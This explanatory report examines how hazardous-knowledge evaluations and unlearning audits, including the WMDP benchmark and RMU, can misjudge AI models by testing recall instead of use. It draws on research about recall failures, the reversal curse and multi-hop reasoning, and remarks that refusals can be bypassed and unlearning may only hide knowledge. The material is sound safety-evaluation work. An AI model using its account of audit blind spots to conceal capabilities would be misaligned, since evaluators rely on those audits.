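# Stating a fact and using it: what tests of dangerous knowledge in AI models measure

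## Storing, recalling and using a fact, and why the difference matters for safety tests

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of documents. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the program, called weights, which come to store facts such as capital cities and boiling points. Some of these facts, in biology, chemistry or computer security, are dangerous or closely related to something dangerous. Developers and outside researchers test for such knowledge before a model is released, and sometimes they try to remove it. For both tasks, they mostly ask the model questions and mark the answers.

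A graded answer shows less about what a model knows and can do than it seems to. A model can store a fact but fail to state it when asked, or state it but fail to use it. Sometimes a model correctly completes a task that depends on a fact it does not state when asked.

### One fact, four tests

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model stores from what it can produce. One fact used to illustrate the distinction is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish group Love and Money in 1985.

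A model has encoded a fact if its weights hold it. To check this, a tester recreates the conditions in which the model learned the fact. For example, the tester might give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article on the band Love and Money, stopping just before the bassist's name, and see whether the model supplies "Bobby Paterson".

Recall means that the model produces the fact when someone asks for it directly, without answer options or the article to prompt it. For example, the model might have to name the bassist who formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

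Recognition means picking the right answer from a list of options. The model gets the same question, but chooses among Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. A blind guess is right one time in four.

A model uses a fact when it reaches a correct answer or action that depends on that fact, even though the question does not ask for it. As an invented example, suppose an archivist files musicians by surname in four drawers (A to F, G to L, M to R and S to Z) and asks a model which drawer should hold the file on Love and Money's founding bassist. The answer is M to R, but the model can only guess unless it can draw on the bassist's name, which the archivist never asks for.

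Calderon and colleagues turned the distinction between storage and access into a scoring rule. They collected eight answers from a model to each question q and computed a grade,

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c counts the correct answers and i the incorrect ones. A model encodes a fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage. It "knows" the fact, in their vocabulary, only if the grade exceeds 0.5 on all four questions in a set that leaves the passage out: two wordings that ask for the bassist and two that ask for the band. One success is enough to show storage, they reason, whereas knowledge ought to survive a change of wording or direction. They also kept models from writing out any reasoning during the encoding tasks, because a model might otherwise work out the missing name from other facts. Failing both tasks is weaker evidence than passing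 one, since the weights may hold a fact that the tasks miss.

The strictness of such a rule matters for safety. Under the all-four rule, a model that succeeds on only three of the four questions about Paterson counts as not knowing the fact. That seems fair as a measure of reliability. But a tester who worries about a user with time to reword a question would probably prefer a laxer rule that counts a single success as knowing the fact.

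The form of the question also affects scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with and without answer options. Models got 427 of 500 answers right with options (85.4%) and 381 without (76.2%). Every model scored 7 to 11 percentage points higher with options. The gap would make sense if recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it, although incomplete open-ended questions and a change of grader may account for part of it.

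Fewer tests measure use than recall. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of how to evaluate models in Korean, sorts 7,340 existing benchmark questions by how much application they require, and 4,482 of them (61.1%) require only recall. Failures to apply knowledge account for 21.1% of wrong answers on the recall questions and 44.0% on the questions that require the most application. The harder questions also require different knowledge, so the increase cannot be attributed to the need for application alone.

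### What decisions rest on the answers

A hazardous-knowledge evaluation estimates whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Developers use its results when deciding whether to release the model, which safeguards to include, and whether to publish the weights so that anyone can download and alter it.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) records one such decision. Meta tested a model that writes and analyses code, using multiple-choice questions on security, biology and chemistry as well as hands-on hacking exercises, and compared it with three models whose weights were already public. Meta judged that the new model performed at or below the level of the others overall, concluded that publication was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks, and released the weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes a similar approach to a much larger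 model. The company rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, meaning that it expected no material shift in the balance between attack and defence compared with similar open models. It noted that scores on one molecular biology test do not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow.

Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they publish them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes every step before release matter more. Test results can also determine how many such steps there are. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes intensive evaluation and outside audit for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and simplified evaluation for models well below them. Under such a scheme, underestimating a model's capabilities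 both supports its release and reduces the checks that might have exposed the mistake.

Even a perfect knowledge score would not measure risk. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, points out that a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to discuss them. But refusal does not remove the capability, and a user who gets past it can use whatever capability the model has.

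### What unlearning tries to do

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Ideally, the changed model would behave as though it had never read certain documents, called the forget set. The rest of the training data is called the retained set. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as exact when the changed model's weights follow the same probability distribution as the weights produced by training on the retained set alone.

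Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so most methods approximate. They adjust the existing weights to make a combined penalty small:

J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r.

Here L_f is a penalty that falls as the model loses the unwanted knowledge, L_r is a penalty that rises as performance on retained material gets worse, and the two λ values set the trade-off between them. Many methods also penalise moving far from the original weights. Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove because a fact or skill may come from documents that nobody has identified. The forget set is then only a sample of the relevant material, and the method has to generalise from it.

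*ConceptGuard* (2026) gives the usual reasons for not relying on data filtering or refusal training. Hazardous text often enters a model through huge collections of web pages or later training by other people, where developers have limited control over filtering. Attackers can also get around refusals. Unlearning is meant to remove the capability itself, but *ConceptGuard* treats it as only a candidate solution because recent work suggests that current methods may hide what they were supposed to delete.

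An unlearning audit checks whether information was successfully removed from a model. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that the system should be unable to "express or leverage the forgotten information". Expressing a fact is recall and leveraging it is use, so an audit made up only of direct questions checks half of this standard. Barez and colleagues add that a model may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. A test of use would detect a rebuilt capability that questions about the deleted fact could not reveal.

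A provider that trusts an audit's verdict might offer the altered model to everyone and keep the original for approved researchers. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which introduces a new unlearning method, cautions that passing current benchmarks does not prove that nobody can ever recover the information. It recommends that developers combine unlearning with careful selection of training data and control over access.

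### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the public work on both problems uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set. (The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the initial release, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives the older figure of 4,157.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Evaluations at the time were private and covered a narrow range of scenarios, so outside researchers had little to work on.

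Publishing a test of weapons knowledge could spread that knowledge, so Li and colleagues used a proxy question set, which asks about knowledge near a hazard in order to estimate hazardous knowledge without asking for it. They chose material that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of what worried them. Similarly, one could judge whether somebody could make a wedding cake by asking about oven temperatures, icing and how to support a heavy tier, without asking for the recipe. Experts flagged questions that came too close to the hazard, and the team dropped them. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped the team check the set against US export controls.

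WMDP is also used to test unlearning, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it as a standard dataset for this. The aim is to lower a model's WMDP score while keeping its scores on general tests high. Li and colleagues introduced their own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text and keeps that activity close to the original when it reads ordinary text. RMU brought scores in biology and cybersecurity close to chance. They did not apply it to chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

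Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. A model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. This interpretation allows for facts that a model has and cannot use, but leaves little room for facts that it uses and does not show. Li and colleagues were aware that outputs can hide knowledge, and they trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of the unlearned models to look for hidden answers. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This is evidence about what the models store, as far as simple probes can detect it, but probing does not test whether a model can complete a task that depends on the missing fact.

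### Where a recall score misleads

Any set of facts falls into four groups, depending on whether a model can recall each fact and whether it can use it. In an example with invented numbers, a tester checks each of 100 harmless facts about bands twice, once with a direct question and once with a task like the archivist's.

| | Used | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 20 (recall overestimates usable capability) | 80 |
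| Not recalled | 10 (recall underestimates usable capability) | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The recall score is 80 and the use score is 70. The model recalls b = 20 facts without using them and uses c = 10 without recalling them. The two tests therefore disagree on b + c = 30 facts, but the gap between the scores is only b − c = 10, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. Someone who saw only the totals might subtract ten points from the recall score and miss how often the tests disagree.

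Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, so the totals don't show how many there are. A recall score of 80 and a use score of 70 are compatible with a c of 0, where the tests disagree on 10 facts and the model can recall every fact it can use. They are also compatible with a c of 20, where the tests disagree on 50 facts and the model can use all 20 facts it failed to recall. A tester has to compare the answers fact by fact to tell these cases apart.

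The bottom row matters most for safety. An evaluator who treats the 20 unrecalled facts as missing may conclude that the model is not capable, when it can still use 10 of them. If a developer had set out to remove those same 20 facts, an auditor who asked only direct questions would wrongly conclude that the removal had fully worked. Both mistakes come from treating a low recall score as evidence of safety.

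WMDP complicates this slightly because its multiple-choice questions test recognition. Models usually find it easier to pick an answer than to produce one, so failing a multiple-choice question is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than failing an open-ended one. But a model that fails may still be able to use the fact, and only a test of use can measure how often that happens.

The opposite mistake, taking a high recall score for real capability, may lead a developer to delay a useful model or restrict it needlessly. The developer may also unlearn too aggressively. Li and colleagues found that RMU removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. A developer can usually revisit these decisions, with some effort. Underestimating a model is harder to correct, because published weights cannot be withdrawn and a provider that believes a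 hazard is gone has less reason to keep guarding against it. Meta's testers evidently had this asymmetry in mind when they chose settings meant to bring out each model's best performance and avoid underestimating it.

Comparing a model with its peers, as Meta and Reflection AI both did, partly solves the problem. If recall understates every model's usable knowledge by about the same amount, the ranking is still correct even though the scores are too low. That assumption fails for an unlearned model, because its developer deliberately lowered its scores on direct questions but not the other models' scores.

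## Facts a model has stored but cannot produce when asked

A model may fail a direct question because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but did not recall it when asked. A grader marks the answer wrong in either case. A user may still be able to get a stored fact out of the model another way, so a low recall score is less reassuring if the model has stored many of the facts it fails to produce. When strong recent models were tested on facts from Wikipedia, most of their failures involved facts they had stored.

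### How a stored fact fails to come out

A model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words). Before writing each token, it turns the text so far, including the question, into long lists of numbers called hidden states. It uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token it could write next. The software running the model picks one, usually among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A stored fact can affect the answer only through those probabilities. If the question leads to a hidden state that favours some other answer, the first token is likely to be wrong, and the model then completes the wrong answer because the text already contains its beginning.

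In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet a simple classifier that used the model's hidden states ranked both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer. The model apparently answered based on the engine, even though it held information that pointed to the bus.

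Many such errors seem to start at the first token of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain a model was at each token of its answers to trivia questions. Uncertainty peaked at the first token, and uncertainty there predicted whether the answer would be correct nearly as well as the average over the whole answer. They then supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model write the rest. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Supplying a random first token lowered accuracy.

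But the correct token is also a hint. An answer that starts with "Vol" cannot be BMW, whatever the model has stored about buses. Sok and colleagues therefore do not count a corrected error as proof of storage. As a further check, they let the models reason in writing without the hint, and the models could correct most of the same errors.

### How common the failure is

The Love and Money questions described earlier come from WikiProfile, a benchmark that Calderon and colleagues built to count these failures. It contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Two test encoding and include the original passage, four test knowledge without the passage, and four are multiple-choice versions that test recognition. A model wrote the questions from Wikipedia pages, and the team discarded a fact if a web search found more than one acceptable answer to any of its questions. They ran 13 models from Google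 and OpenAI with and without written reasoning (the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer) and collected about 4.5 million responses.

The rules described earlier, which require one success for encoding and all four for knowledge, sort the facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
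|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without written reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with written reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with written reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

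Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, then among the strongest models, had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without written reasoning, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts that they were tested on, even though they had encoded them. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25 to 33%.) With written reasoning, these failures fell to 11% and 12%.

Increasing a model's size improves its storage of facts more than its access to them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion weights) to the largest (27 billion), encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall.

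Written reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but did not directly know. This is surprising, since each question depends on one fact and leaves nothing to work out. The models also gave the correct answer in a larger share of their attempts. That rules out an explanation Calderon and colleagues considered, that reasoning only makes answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by luck. Inference from other facts does not easily explain the recovery either, because it ought to help with facts that the model had not encoded, and written reasoning recovered fewer than 20% of those. By such inference, a model could guess that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk if it knew that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

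The researchers concluded that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored, perhaps because writing down related details recreates some of the context in which it learned them. Their evidence that the model isn't inferring the facts instead is weaker, because a model that never stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The benefit may also require special training. When the researchers simply told Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models found some correct answers they had missed before but gave correct answers less consistently.

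A safety test that switches off written reasoning can considerably underestimate a model's knowledge. Such a test would count about 15% of the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-5 as unknown, even though the models could produce them for a user who left reasoning on.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are more common for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Written reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

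Much of the technical knowledge that worries safety testers is presumably rarer in training text than the histories of well-known bands. If models have as much trouble recalling it as they do recalling stored facts from seldom-visited pages, direct questions would understate this knowledge more than they understate general knowledge. WikiProfile cannot confirm this because it covers only encyclopedic facts.

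A model trained on a fact in one order can also fail to produce it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained versions of GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 wordings of each fact, always with the description before the name. The largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked with the name. For facts trained with the name first, the correct name was no more probable than a random one when the question gave the description.

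The failure was milder with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues asked for the child of each parent it had named, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name her son. Llama models showed the same asymmetry, although they had not been trained to avoid questions about private individuals, as GPT-4 might have been. GPT-4 could also reverse a statement that appeared in the prompt, so the failure did not come from an inability to make the logical step.

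In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions.

Calderon and colleagues infer from WikiProfile that models have learned many real facts in both directions but struggle to produce them in reverse. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions about encoded facts and 74% of reversed ones. But in the multiple-choice versions, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

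That inference probably does not extend to the invented composer. Berglund's team showed their models each fact in only one order, and even the models' probabilities showed no trace of the reversed fact. A fact from Wikipedia, by contrast, may appear in both orders across the many documents that repeat it. The multiple-choice result could also arise because the answer to a reversed question is often the article's title, and a prominent name may be easier to pick from a list. A model that fails a reversed question may therefore have no usable link in that direction, or it may have one it cannot access.

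### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

Models may need to learn how to retrieve facts separately from learning the facts. An early source for this idea is *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), a series of studies that trained models from scratch on synthetic text. When the training text included questions and answers about some of the people in it, the models could also answer questions about other people who appeared only in ordinary prose.

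Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, isolated the effect with a two-stage experiment. They trained two copies of a model with 410 million weights on facts about invented countries and their capitals. In the first stage, they trained one copy on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." They trained the other on the same facts in five forms, including a question and a short command. In the second stage, they trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

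Both copies learned the new facts, completing "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% and 99.7% of the time. The researchers then tried a form that neither copy had seen in training, a list entry reading "- Capital of X:". The copy trained only on statements gave the right capital 0.0% of the time, and the other copy 97.7%. Making the second stage four times as long left the statement-only copy at zero.

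The model evidently carried over a skill from the first stage rather than information about capitals. Practice on currencies raised list-form accuracy on the new capitals to 90.0%, and practice on capitals deliberately matched to the wrong countries raised it to 63.9%. But accuracy on the possessive form, "X's capital is", rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%.

The final words of a request had the most influence, so Jang and colleagues examined the hidden state just before the answer. They replaced this state in a failing list request with the one from a successful statement request, and accuracy on the list form rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap cut accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%. A random state of the same size did not restore accuracy, while a state from a question about a different country worked almost as well as one from a question about the same country. The state therefore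 seems to carry something like an instruction to retrieve, separate from the particular fact.

This state also matters during learning. In another run, the researchers kept the training sentences the same but shifted the state towards the one that a different request form produces, then stopped the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form that had previously failed, was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after a random shift.

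The extreme figures probably will not hold for large commercial models. The models in these experiments had at most about 1.5 billion weights, most of the facts were fictional, and each target fact appeared in one rigid sentence pattern. Ordinary training text is far more varied, and developers train commercial models on many kinds of request. One of the other small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already retrieved 60.3% of the facts in list form without intervention. In 104 comparisons across 13 models, Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing wording close to Wikipedia's with a conversational version, as one would expect if those models had already learned to handle ordinary questions.

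A model can learn a fact almost perfectly and still fail completely on one form of request, so that failure alone cannot show that the fact is absent. This matters most for models just trained on a narrow set of material, because such training may teach facts without teaching the model to retrieve them when asked in other ways.

### Recognition without recall

A model may also recognise a fact before it can recall it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight open models and tested throughout training whether the models could answer a question about each fact and whether they could judge if a proposed answer was correct. The models consistently became able to judge answers before they could produce them. At some points, their judgments were well above chance while they could produce almost none of the answers.

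When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the ability to produce answers fell sharply, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. A model can therefore still store a fact that it no longer gives as an answer. Commercial models showed a similar pattern on real data. At one stage, they could verify events such as old basketball scores more reliably than they could state them.

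A model can still recognize an answer that is no longer useful. Davidson and colleagues changed the answers to some training facts. The models gave the new answer when asked directly, but when asked to judge both answers, they accepted the old one as well. A yes therefore shows that the model has retained an association, but not that it would prefer that answer to the alternatives.

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap with words instead of facts. They gave six open models definitions and asked for the matching words, using 1,503 English and 903 Chinese items. A model failed an item if none of its 21 attempts produced an acceptable word. The models failed on 15 to 29% of the English items and 57 to 72% of the harder Chinese ones. The models then chose the word from four options, shown in several orders. Among failures with a clear result, recognised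 words outnumbered unrecognised ones by about 11 to 1 in English and 5 to 1 in Chinese.

A definition can give the answer away in a multiple-choice test, so these ratios overstate what the models had stored. When the researchers replaced the correct word with a plausible wrong one, models chose the replacement 28 to 41% of the time. A stronger test gave models the word's first letter instead of a list of options. Qwen2.5-72B had answered "isolationism" 21 times when given a definition of "unilateralism", but once told that the word began with u, it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. Across all the English failures, models produced the correct word in 61.6% of cases when given the correct first letter, 11.2% when they tried again without a hint, and 4.8% when given a wrong letter.

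Xia and colleagues could not tell whether the hint helped the model retrieve a word or only narrowed a search for words that fit the definition. The effect did not extend to other knowledge, as the same hint led to correct answers on only 2.0% of 300 items that were not about words, including arithmetic. Two differences between the tests may explain why Sok's team found a large effect on trivia. Sok's team gave the first token as a hint, which often contains several letters and so reveals more. They also counted any question that a model got wrong once, while Xia and colleagues used items that a model had got wrong 21 times.

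Asking a model whether it knows a fact is no substitute for testing the model. Xia's team let models report that a word was on the tip of the tongue, but these reports did not distinguish words the models could recognise from words they could not.

### Knowledge that shows only inside the model

All of these tests rely on what a model writes or chooses. Gekhman and colleagues compared such outward signs with information in the hidden states. For each question they collected many correct and incorrect answers and scored every one. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer outscores the incorrect one:

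K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

The Volvo question had two correct candidates and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked three pairs correctly (K = 3/8), while the classifier that read the hidden states ranked all eight correctly (K = 1).

The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For every model, the classifier found more knowledge than any measure based on the model's outputs. The relative difference averaged 40%. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A tester can therefore underestimate what a model knows even after repeating a question many times.

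But a classifier that reads hidden states can mistake a false answer for a known fact. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that when a false answer comes from a strong association in the training data, the hidden states look much as they do when a model correctly recalls a fact. The states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations, and much less whether the answer is true. Gekhman's team reduced this risk by ranking answers to the same question against one another, but it remains a concern for probes in general, including those Li and colleagues used to look for hidden answers after unlearning.

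Even when the classifier is right, it shows only that the hidden states contain enough information to separate good answers from bad ones. A user may still be unable to get the model to give the answer, and the model may be unable to use it in a task.

### How far the gap depends on the definition

The size of the gap between storage and recall depends heavily on how researchers define "stored". Calderon's team define encoding by behaviour, and the passage they supply may help a model guess, even though they avoided easily guessed answers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, instead look for the correct answer among a model's most probable candidates, whether or not the model chooses it. They count more knowledge as retained when they include more candidates. Gekhman's classifier would count a different set of facts as stored.

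WikiProfile's scoring rules also widen the gap between the facts a model encodes and the facts it knows, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two questions but as known only if it passes all four. A model that passed each question 90% of the time, with or without the passage, would have no special difficulty with recall. Yet if its successes were independent, it would be scored as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and knowing only 0.9⁴ = 66%. In practice, answers about the same fact tend to be right or wrong together, so the rules create a smaller gap than this.

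According to the published figures, GPT-5 failed to directly recall about 35% of its encoded facts when it had to pass all four questions, but the figure would be 17% if a tester counted only the two direct questions.

Strict scoring can also make a model seem to recall less than it does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on medical multiple-choice questions. Its score on open trivia questions fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its multiple-choice scores on other subjects barely changed. The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had got right before the training and wrong after it, and found that 77.3% of the failures came from answers that were too long or in the wrong format for a strict marking rule. Calderon's team were less exposed to this problem because they used a model to judge whether answers were correct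 and left partly correct answers out of the grade.

Some of their findings do not depend on the threshold they chose for success. When they raised it from more than half of a model's answers to more than 99%, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and written reasoning still recovered more than a tenth of them. Written reasoning also helped with encoded facts several times as often as with the rest, which suggests that the "encoded" label reflects a real difference.

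The 34% figure for GPT-5 is best read as a measure of unreliable recall, not as the share of stored facts that a persistent questioner could never extract. It includes facts the model can state in one direction but not the other, and facts it can state after some written reasoning.

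## Facts a model can state but fails to combine or apply

A model may recall every fact a task requires and still get the task wrong. It may fail to combine the facts. For example, it may know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Lennon married Yoko Ono, but answer incorrectly when asked who married the performer of "Imagine". It may also fail to apply what it knows to a particular case. For example, it may correctly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme and then write four lines that do not rhyme.

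A recall test can overestimate what a model can do if the model fails either to combine the facts it recalls or to apply them. The distinction matters because writing out its reasoning helps a model a great deal with combining facts but much less with applying them.

### The compositionality gap

A single-hop question depends on one fact, and a multi-hop question depends on a chain of two or more. The question about "Imagine" has two hops. The entity that links them, here Lennon, is called the bridge entity. The question never names him, so the model has to identify him before it can recall who his wife is. A model that answers without writing out any steps has to combine the facts inside the network, which is called latent reasoning.

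Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure of this failure in 2022. They asked the GPT-3 family of models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects, and found that the models often missed a question after answering both of its parts correctly. The compositionality gap is the share of questions for which this happens:

gap = M / N.

Here N is the number of multi-hop questions for which the model answers every single-hop part correctly, and M is the number of those questions it gets wrong. Suppose a tester asks 200 two-hop questions. The model answers both parts correctly for 120 of them, but gets 48 of those 120 wrong when the parts are combined. The gap, M/N, is 48/120, or 40%. The measure excludes the other 80 questions, so missing knowledge does not inflate the gap, and the model gets no credit for answering a combined question correctly after failing one of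 its parts.

Unreliable recall can produce a gap between stating facts and combining them. It can also widen the gap between the facts a model encodes and those it knows. Suppose a model combines facts perfectly but recalls each one in only 90% of independent attempts. After stating two facts separately, it would recall both again 0.9² = 81% of the time, which leaves a gap of 19%. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model can't combine facts, unless the tester has checked each fact several times.

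The gaps in practice are usually much larger. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested newer models on four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest model (1 billion weights) to 39% for the largest (405 billion). Most of the drop occurred among the smaller models, and the version of the largest model that Meta had trained to follow instructions did no better than the 70-billion model.

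Models combine facts much better when the prompt states the facts than when they must recall them. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to six real facts from Wikidata, a public database. A two-hop question asks, for example, in what year the director of *Jaws* was born. The researchers tested each model only on chains whose facts it could state individually. With reasoning switched off, three models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37 to 64% of the two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop ones.

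So the models could follow a short chain when the prompt supplied its links, but had trouble when they had to recall the links from their weights. Even with the links in the prompt, the best of the three models answered only 29% of six-hop questions correctly, and the other two did no better than chance. The models also struggled with short chains when the prompt gave the links as a bare list of connections among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points. They almost always named a direct neighbour of a given point, but named a point two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time.

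A correct answer does not prove that a model combined facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links two facts, by converting the model's hidden states at each stage of processing into the words they most resembled. When a small Llama model translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared clearly in these states. But the director did not appear when the same model gave the birth year of a film's director, and the model seemed to go straight from the film to the year. Whether such traces appeared in a task was only weakly related to the model's accuracy on it.

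The method can miss information that the network holds in another form, so the director may have been present but undetected. But we would also expect a direct route if the model had learned to associate the film with the year. Some test designers try to rule out such associations. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, for example, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training.

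### Why the middle link may arrive too late

A language model computes its hidden states in a stack of layers, each revising the output of the layer below. It runs through the layers once, from bottom to top, for each token it generates. Earlier research suggests that each fact is stored mainly in a few neighbouring layers.

To name the wife of the performer of "Imagine" in one pass, the network has to find Lennon first and his wife second. If the link from the song to Lennon is in layer 20 and the link from Lennon to Ono is in layer 10, the network fails because it has already passed layer 10 when it finds Lennon and cannot go back.

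Writing out the reasoning removes the problem, because once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text and the next pass can use it from the first layer.

Work by Biran and colleagues in 2024 supports part of this account. They found that a model often identifies the bridge entity but that its later layers do not use it. The account may still be too simple. It assumes that models carry out the hops one after another in successive layers, which *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions.

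If this explanation is right, a network that stored facts in random layers should answer about half of two-hop questions correctly, because about half of all pairs of facts would happen to be in the right order. It should do better if it stored some facts in more than one place. In an experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), models answered far fewer than half correctly.

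### Facts learned separately

Balesni and colleagues made up facts so that a model could not have picked up the combined answer from its training data. They generated 693 triplets, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, on both facts in every triplet, with 30 wordings of each. For 450 triplets, the training also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The researchers kept the two-hop questions about the other 243 triplets for the test.

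The models recalled the single facts perfectly and answered the new two-hop questions well when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. In the two open models, the correct city was no more probable than a city from another triplet, so the failure was not due to a wrong answer being only slightly more probable than the right one.

Chance-level accuracy is well below the one-half expected if the facts were stored in random layers. The researchers tested the timing explanation by training the Llama model on the marriages in its lower layers and on the birthplaces in higher ones. The model still could not combine the facts, even though they were now in a usable order. Next, the researchers trained one of the lower layers to represent the spouse whenever the model read a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the questions it trained on, but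 not for new ones.

Putting both facts about a triplet in the same training document did help, as did putting them both in the prompt. The improvement from shared documents may not reflect much reasoning, because Russ and Showing then appear close together and the model can learn to associate them directly.

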